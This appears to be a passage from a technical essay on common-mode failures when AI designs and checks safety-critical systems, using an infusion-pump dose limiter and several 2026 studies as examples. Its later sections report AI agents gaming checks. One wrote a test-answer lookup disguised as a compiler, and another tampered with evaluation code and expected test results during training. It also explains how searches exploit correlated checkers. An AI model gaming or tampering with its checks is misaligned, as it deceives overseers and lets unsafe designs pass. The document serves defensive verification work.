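To find what the assessors share, the team makes a table with one row for each assessor. Each row records who or what wrote the assessor's specification, model, configuration, harness or test plan, which document that author worked from, and who read the result. Any author or document that appears in several rows could cause a common-mode failure.

Suppose an AI designs the dose limiter of an infusion pump, which gives a patient a painkiller at the press of a button. The hospital requires that the pump "must not deliver more than 4 mg in any hour". The AI summarises the hospital's requirements in a note, where it writes this limit as 4 mg per clock hour. The limiter therefore resets its count on the hour, and a patient can receive 4 mg just before ten o'clock and another 4 mg just after.

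| Assessor | Input | Who wrote it | What the assessment relies on | Who read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer from another company | Review instructions | Safety engineer | Design AI's note | Design AI |
| Proof assistant | Formal specification | Design AI | Design AI's note | Design AI |
| Model checker | Model and property | Design AI | Design AI's note | Design AI |
| Static analyzer | Rules and settings | Software team | Company's coding rules | Software team |
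| Tests | Harness and expected results | Second AI | Design AI's note | Design AI |
| Bench trial | Test plan and limits | Test engineer | Design AI's note | Test engineer |
| Pharmacist's review | Summary of design and results | Design AI | Design AI's note | Pharmacist |

Six of the seven rows depend on the design AI's note, although the assessors look fairly diverse. The seventh, the static analyzer, has no rules about doses. The proof correctly shows that the pump never delivers more than 4 mg in a clock hour. The test engineer collects real fluid from ten o'clock to eleven and measures 4 mg. The pharmacist reads that the pump "keeps to 4 mg per hour" and approves it.

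To use the table, the team crosses out one entry at a time and asks which assessors could still object if everything from that source were wrong. With the note crossed out, no assessor can catch a wrong dose limit. The last column shows that the design AI reads four of the results, so it could dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm.

Giving the test engineer the hospital's own wording would help, although the engineer could also misread "any hour". It would be better to ask the pharmacist for a few examples before the pharmacist sees the design. One example might be a patient who has received 4 mg since 9:50 and must get nothing more at 10:05. If the team uses these examples for the specification, the tests and the trial, the examples become a shared source too, so a second pharmacist should check them.

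In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), the same AI contributed to nearly every part of the project and its checks. The system, based on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor. In 30 minutes it produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, including specifications and proofs. The model then wrote 265 tests, all of which the program passed, and the researchers used those tests as the starting inputs for a fuzzer. The fuzzer ran 98.2 million inputs without a crash or a hang. Nobody reviewed the specifications, code or proofs while the system was building the program.

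The agents that wrote the code and the theorems worked from the same plan, which another agent had derived from the RISC-V manual. The plan included the rule that one jump instruction must set the last bit of its target address to zero. If the plan had omitted this rule, the code and theorems would probably have omitted it too, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes and hangs could easily have missed the error. The proofs are still good evidence that the code contains no mistakes that violate its theorems.

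Klaus and colleagues used more varied sources when they verified cryptographic code. Rule-based tools translated the code into Lean, and some specifications came from libraries of general cryptographic definitions. For simpler functions, the researchers wrote the specification by hand to mirror the translated code, so an error in the code could still have passed into the specification. The table therefore needs a column for sources as well as one for authors.

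DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks on the most critical software. It also requires developers to qualify a tool that replaces a check if nobody verifies the tool's output.

### The shared-source formula

Suppose that a share *s* of all faults come from a source that defeats every assessor. Each assessor *i* misses any other fault with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the rest. Then

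P(all miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₙ*

This is a special case of the covariance model in which there are some faults that no assessor can find. The following table uses invented numbers. The table starts with three assessors that miss 10%, 20% and 30% of ordinary faults, and a shared source that accounts for 2% of all faults.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Faults that all assessors miss |
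|---|---|---|
| Three assessors | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 | 2.6% |
| Add a fourth that misses 10% | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0006 | 2.1% |
| Halve *s* instead | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.006 | 1.6% |
| Give the weakest assessor a separate source instead | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.006 | 1.2% |

Adding assessors cannot bring the result below 2% if they all use the shared source. In the last row, the weakest assessor no longer depends on that source, so it catches 70% of the faults that all the assessors used to miss, assuming it finds them as easily as other faults.

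With these miss rates, adding an assessor helps more than halving *s* unless *s* is above about 1.1%. But developers rarely know *s*, because an assessment that finds nothing looks the same whether the design is sound or every assessor has missed the fault.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar limit for panels of AI judges that give numerical scores. If every judge gives confidently worded answers two points too many, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better, so nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. Finding it requires an outside reference, but errors in the reference look like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two references that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a judge that is not on the panel.

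### What each layer caught

Some studies of combined systems report what each layer found. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an AI auditor alongside rule-based checks on scientific work. One experiment used 74 small reports, each with a log, a results file and a planted fault. In 49 cases the documents disagreed with one another, and in the other 25 they all contained the same wrong number.

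The rule-based check traced every number to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent cases and none of the 25 consistent ones. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent cases, usually by working out the correct result from the program, although two of its findings relied on wrong calculations. Comparing the reports with a fresh run of each program missed four faults because the correct results were close to zero and the comparison's fixed tolerance was too loose for numbers that small.

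A shared source tends to produce consistent errors like these 25, so a check that only compares documents gives little protection against them. The auditor did well because it could calculate the answer independently. It could not have calculated the pump's limit, which depends on what the hospital intended.

Dong also planted 140 faults, such as mixed units or swapped columns, in small tables of scientific data and gave the tables to the AI auditor and a rule-based validator.

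| | Found by validator | Missed by validator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by AI | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Missed by AI | 47 | 28 | 75 |
| Total | 92 | 48 | 140 |

If Dong's AI and non-learned method had missed faults independently, they would have shared about 26 misses (48 × 75 ÷ 140). They shared 28. Song's two AI reviewers were further from independence, with about 20% more shared misses than expected. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but Dong's result is direct evidence that an AI and a non-learned method can fail almost independently.

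The two assessors also found different kinds of fault. The AI noticed that atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. Someone had converted the average to another unit. The AI missed all 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column. However, both assessors relied on the same description of each table, so a mistake in it could have misled both. The planted faults left these descriptions correct.

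Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, divided the work differently. They wanted to remove the false alarms from 200 static-analysis warnings about Android drivers. Forty of the warnings pointed to real bugs. An AI wrote a small harness around each suspicious piece of code, and a more precise analyzer, Frama-C/Eva, determined whether the error could occur in that harness.

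One driver checked that a user's number was no greater than 16, then converted it from 64 bits to 32. A very large negative number passed the check and became 17, which made the program write past the end of an array. An AI might assume that users enter only numbers from 0 to 16 and build that range into the harness. The analyzer would then correctly report that the harness is safe, but the bug would remain in the driver.

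Li and colleagues therefore made the harness allow every value of the input's type, and added automatic checks for other ways in which it might hide an error. They tested each part of this design with GPT-5.5:

| Inputs in the harness | Harness checked | Final decision | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by AI | No | Analyzer | 116 | 9 |
| Full range | No | Analyzer | 99 | 1 |
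| Full range | Yes | AI | 98 | 4 |
| Full range | Yes | Analyzer | 102 | 0 |

A general coding agent that made the decision by itself removed 124 false alarms but lost 18 real bugs. When the researchers told it to be especially careful not to lose real bugs, it still lost 11.

This is strong evidence for letting the analyzer decide and for restricting what the AI can put in the harness. However, losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a true loss rate of about 7%, and Li and colleagues developed their harness checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. The safer arrangement also still left developers with 58 false alarms to examine.

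*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that standard static analysis covers none of the design faults the paper's review process targets, but it examined only five pieces of work. Low overlap can also come from false alarms and failed runs, as with the C++ tools that Mahmud and colleagues compared.

### Estimating the remaining dependence

The most direct estimate comes from running the same seeded faults through every method. The team should plant these faults in the documents as well as in the code. For the pump, it could change a different limit in the design AI's note, have the AIs and engineers prepare their inputs from the altered note, and see whether any assessor objects. Such tests show how often every assessor would miss an error in the note. Estimating *s* also requires knowing how often the note is wrong, which the team can learn only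 by comparing earlier notes with what customers wanted.

Seeded faults can understate the danger, because people plant only errors they have thought of. If the whole team believes that "any hour" means a clock hour, no one will plant that misreading, and the assessors may find every seeded fault while the real one remains. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) reports that a checker for payment systems found every planted defect, but advises interpreting that score narrowly. Of the checker's 515 findings, 210 required information from three files, so faults planted within single files would not have measured its ability to find these.

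Seeded faults that come only from an AI may cover a narrow range. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that human errors are much more varied than those of language models, which cluster tightly. Faults from past incidents are a useful addition because at least some of them surprised the people involved.

A team can also estimate the number of remaining faults from the overlap between two assessors' findings. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one assessor finds *n*₁ faults, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

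*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

The reasoning is that the second assessor should find the same share of the first one's faults as of all faults. This requires independent findings, and the two experiments with known totals show how much that matters:

| Pair of assessors | Estimated total | True total | Estimated faults missed by both | Actual faults missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's validator and AI auditor | 92 × 65 ÷ 45 = 133 | 140 | 21 | 28 |
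| Song's two AI reviewers | 56 × 64 ÷ 35 = 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |

With the two AI reviewers, the estimate left out nearly three-quarters of the remaining faults. Faults that both assessors miss aren't counted in *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*, so the method can't detect the effect of a shared source.

The estimate also depends on who decides that two findings describe the same fault. In *IACDM* (2026), which compared findings from 19 ways of reviewing software projects, the loosest matching reduced 1,029 defects to 668. Strict matching can make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. False alarms similarly inflate the estimate unless someone removes them first.

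A third approach is to replace the author or source of one input, leave everything else unchanged and see which verdicts change. If the pump passed the old test plan but fails a new one based on the hospital's own words, one of the two plans must be wrong. If no verdict changes, the evidence is weaker, because both authors may have misread the requirement in the same way.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment, in which the researchers added a misleading sentence to programming tasks without changing the correct solutions. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a selector chose one of them using tests that a model had written. With one model and benchmark, the share of tasks with at least one correct program stayed at 78.7%, but the share where the selector chose a correct program fell from 74.7% to 68.7%. When the researchers kept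 the same programs but removed the misleading sentence from the prompts used for selection, wrong selections fell with all three models they tried. Adding more tests from the original source helped little. The models were small and are now old, so the method matters more than the percentages.

### Search against the checks

The shared-source formula assumes that faults arise without regard to the checks. This fails if an AI tries many designs and keeps one that passes, or if its training rewards it for passing. Suppose a check accepts every correct design and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the designs that pass are wrong if half of the AI's designs are correct, but 91% are wrong if only one in 1,000 is correct. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where accepted answers were more often false when the model had needed more attempts.

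Independent checks make a search take longer to find a wrong design that passes them all, but they don't prevent it. If three checks each accept 1% of wrong designs independently, about one wrong design in a million passes all three, so a search through ten million wrong designs would find about ten. A designer that learns from each result may need far fewer attempts, and it only has to find one wrong design that all the checks miss, as happened with the bogus Collatz proof.

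Afrin and Shihab calculated how much protection a panel of judges gives when a search picks the highest-scoring answer. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five of them reduces the variance of the error to 44% of one judge's, and adding more judges can never bring it below 30%. Their bound on how far the panel overrates the winner grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the part of the bound due to search by about 41%. The bound does not cover a search that learns where the judges are wrong and concentrates on those cases.

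Training can produce such a search. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several AI evaluators became more accurate at first, but its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising. *Helping or Herding* (2023) had already found that panels of reward models reduce this problem without eliminating it.

Incomplete non-learned checks have the same weakness. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs by repeated search, exploited checks that tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points. A function can be positive at every point on a grid but negative between them.

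Hiding some checks from the designer makes this harder. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, and further search did not reliably close the gap.

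Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Some of the gap may be ordinary failure to make the features work together, but one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. In either case, the hidden tests exposed faults that the visible ones had missed. Once the designer has used the results of the hidden tests to revise a design, those tests are no longer hidden, and the team needs new ones.

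The team should also freeze the specification, acceptance limits and harness before the search starts, and store them where the designer can't change them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team behind the Qwen models, reports that a coding agent tampered with the evaluation code in 8% of the training runs reviewed and with the tests' expected results in 4%. Filtering out poor tasks and monitoring the agent's actions reduced the share of benchmark tasks it solved by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%. A frozen specification may still be wrong, so people need a way to change it, but they should then repeat every check that depends on it.

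Checks also become less reliable as AI designers improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, proposes repeating this measurement throughout training, using verifiers that the robot never trains against.

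A more varied set of checkers helps only if the team combines their verdicts sensibly. Suppose three independent checkers each have an 80% chance of accepting a particular wrong design. A majority vote accepts it about 90% of the time, which is worse than one checker alone. If a single objection can block the design, the chance falls to about 51%.

### The cost of more checks

Letting any single assessor block a design also blocks more sound ones. If three assessors each wrongly object to 5% of sound designs, independently of one another, 14% of those designs receive at least one objection. With ten assessors, 40% do. Dong observed the same trade-off when an AI auditor read short programs repeatedly. The auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight combined, but over those eight it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. When 20 readings from three groups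 of models were combined, they caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

Examining each objection takes time that people could spend reading the specification. Each tool also needs settings, updates and a row in the provenance table. These demands are a good reason to use fewer checks with better foundations. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives a mathematical example. The researchers used AI and ordinary approximate arithmetic to search for a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. They then recalculated the final result with exact fractions, rounding every logarithm in the safe direction. This single check rules out the rounding errors that the search might have exploited, which many repetitions of the approximate calculation could not do.

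Few engineering requirements are as precise as that bound. Relying on one check also leaves nothing to catch a fault in the checker, and a second proof kernel is an easy precaution because it needs no new specification. For the pump, a second AI reviewer that relies on the same note would be a poor use of money. The team would gain more from an hour with the pharmacist, a bench trial based on the hospital's own requirement, and a proof against a specification that includes the pharmacist's examples.
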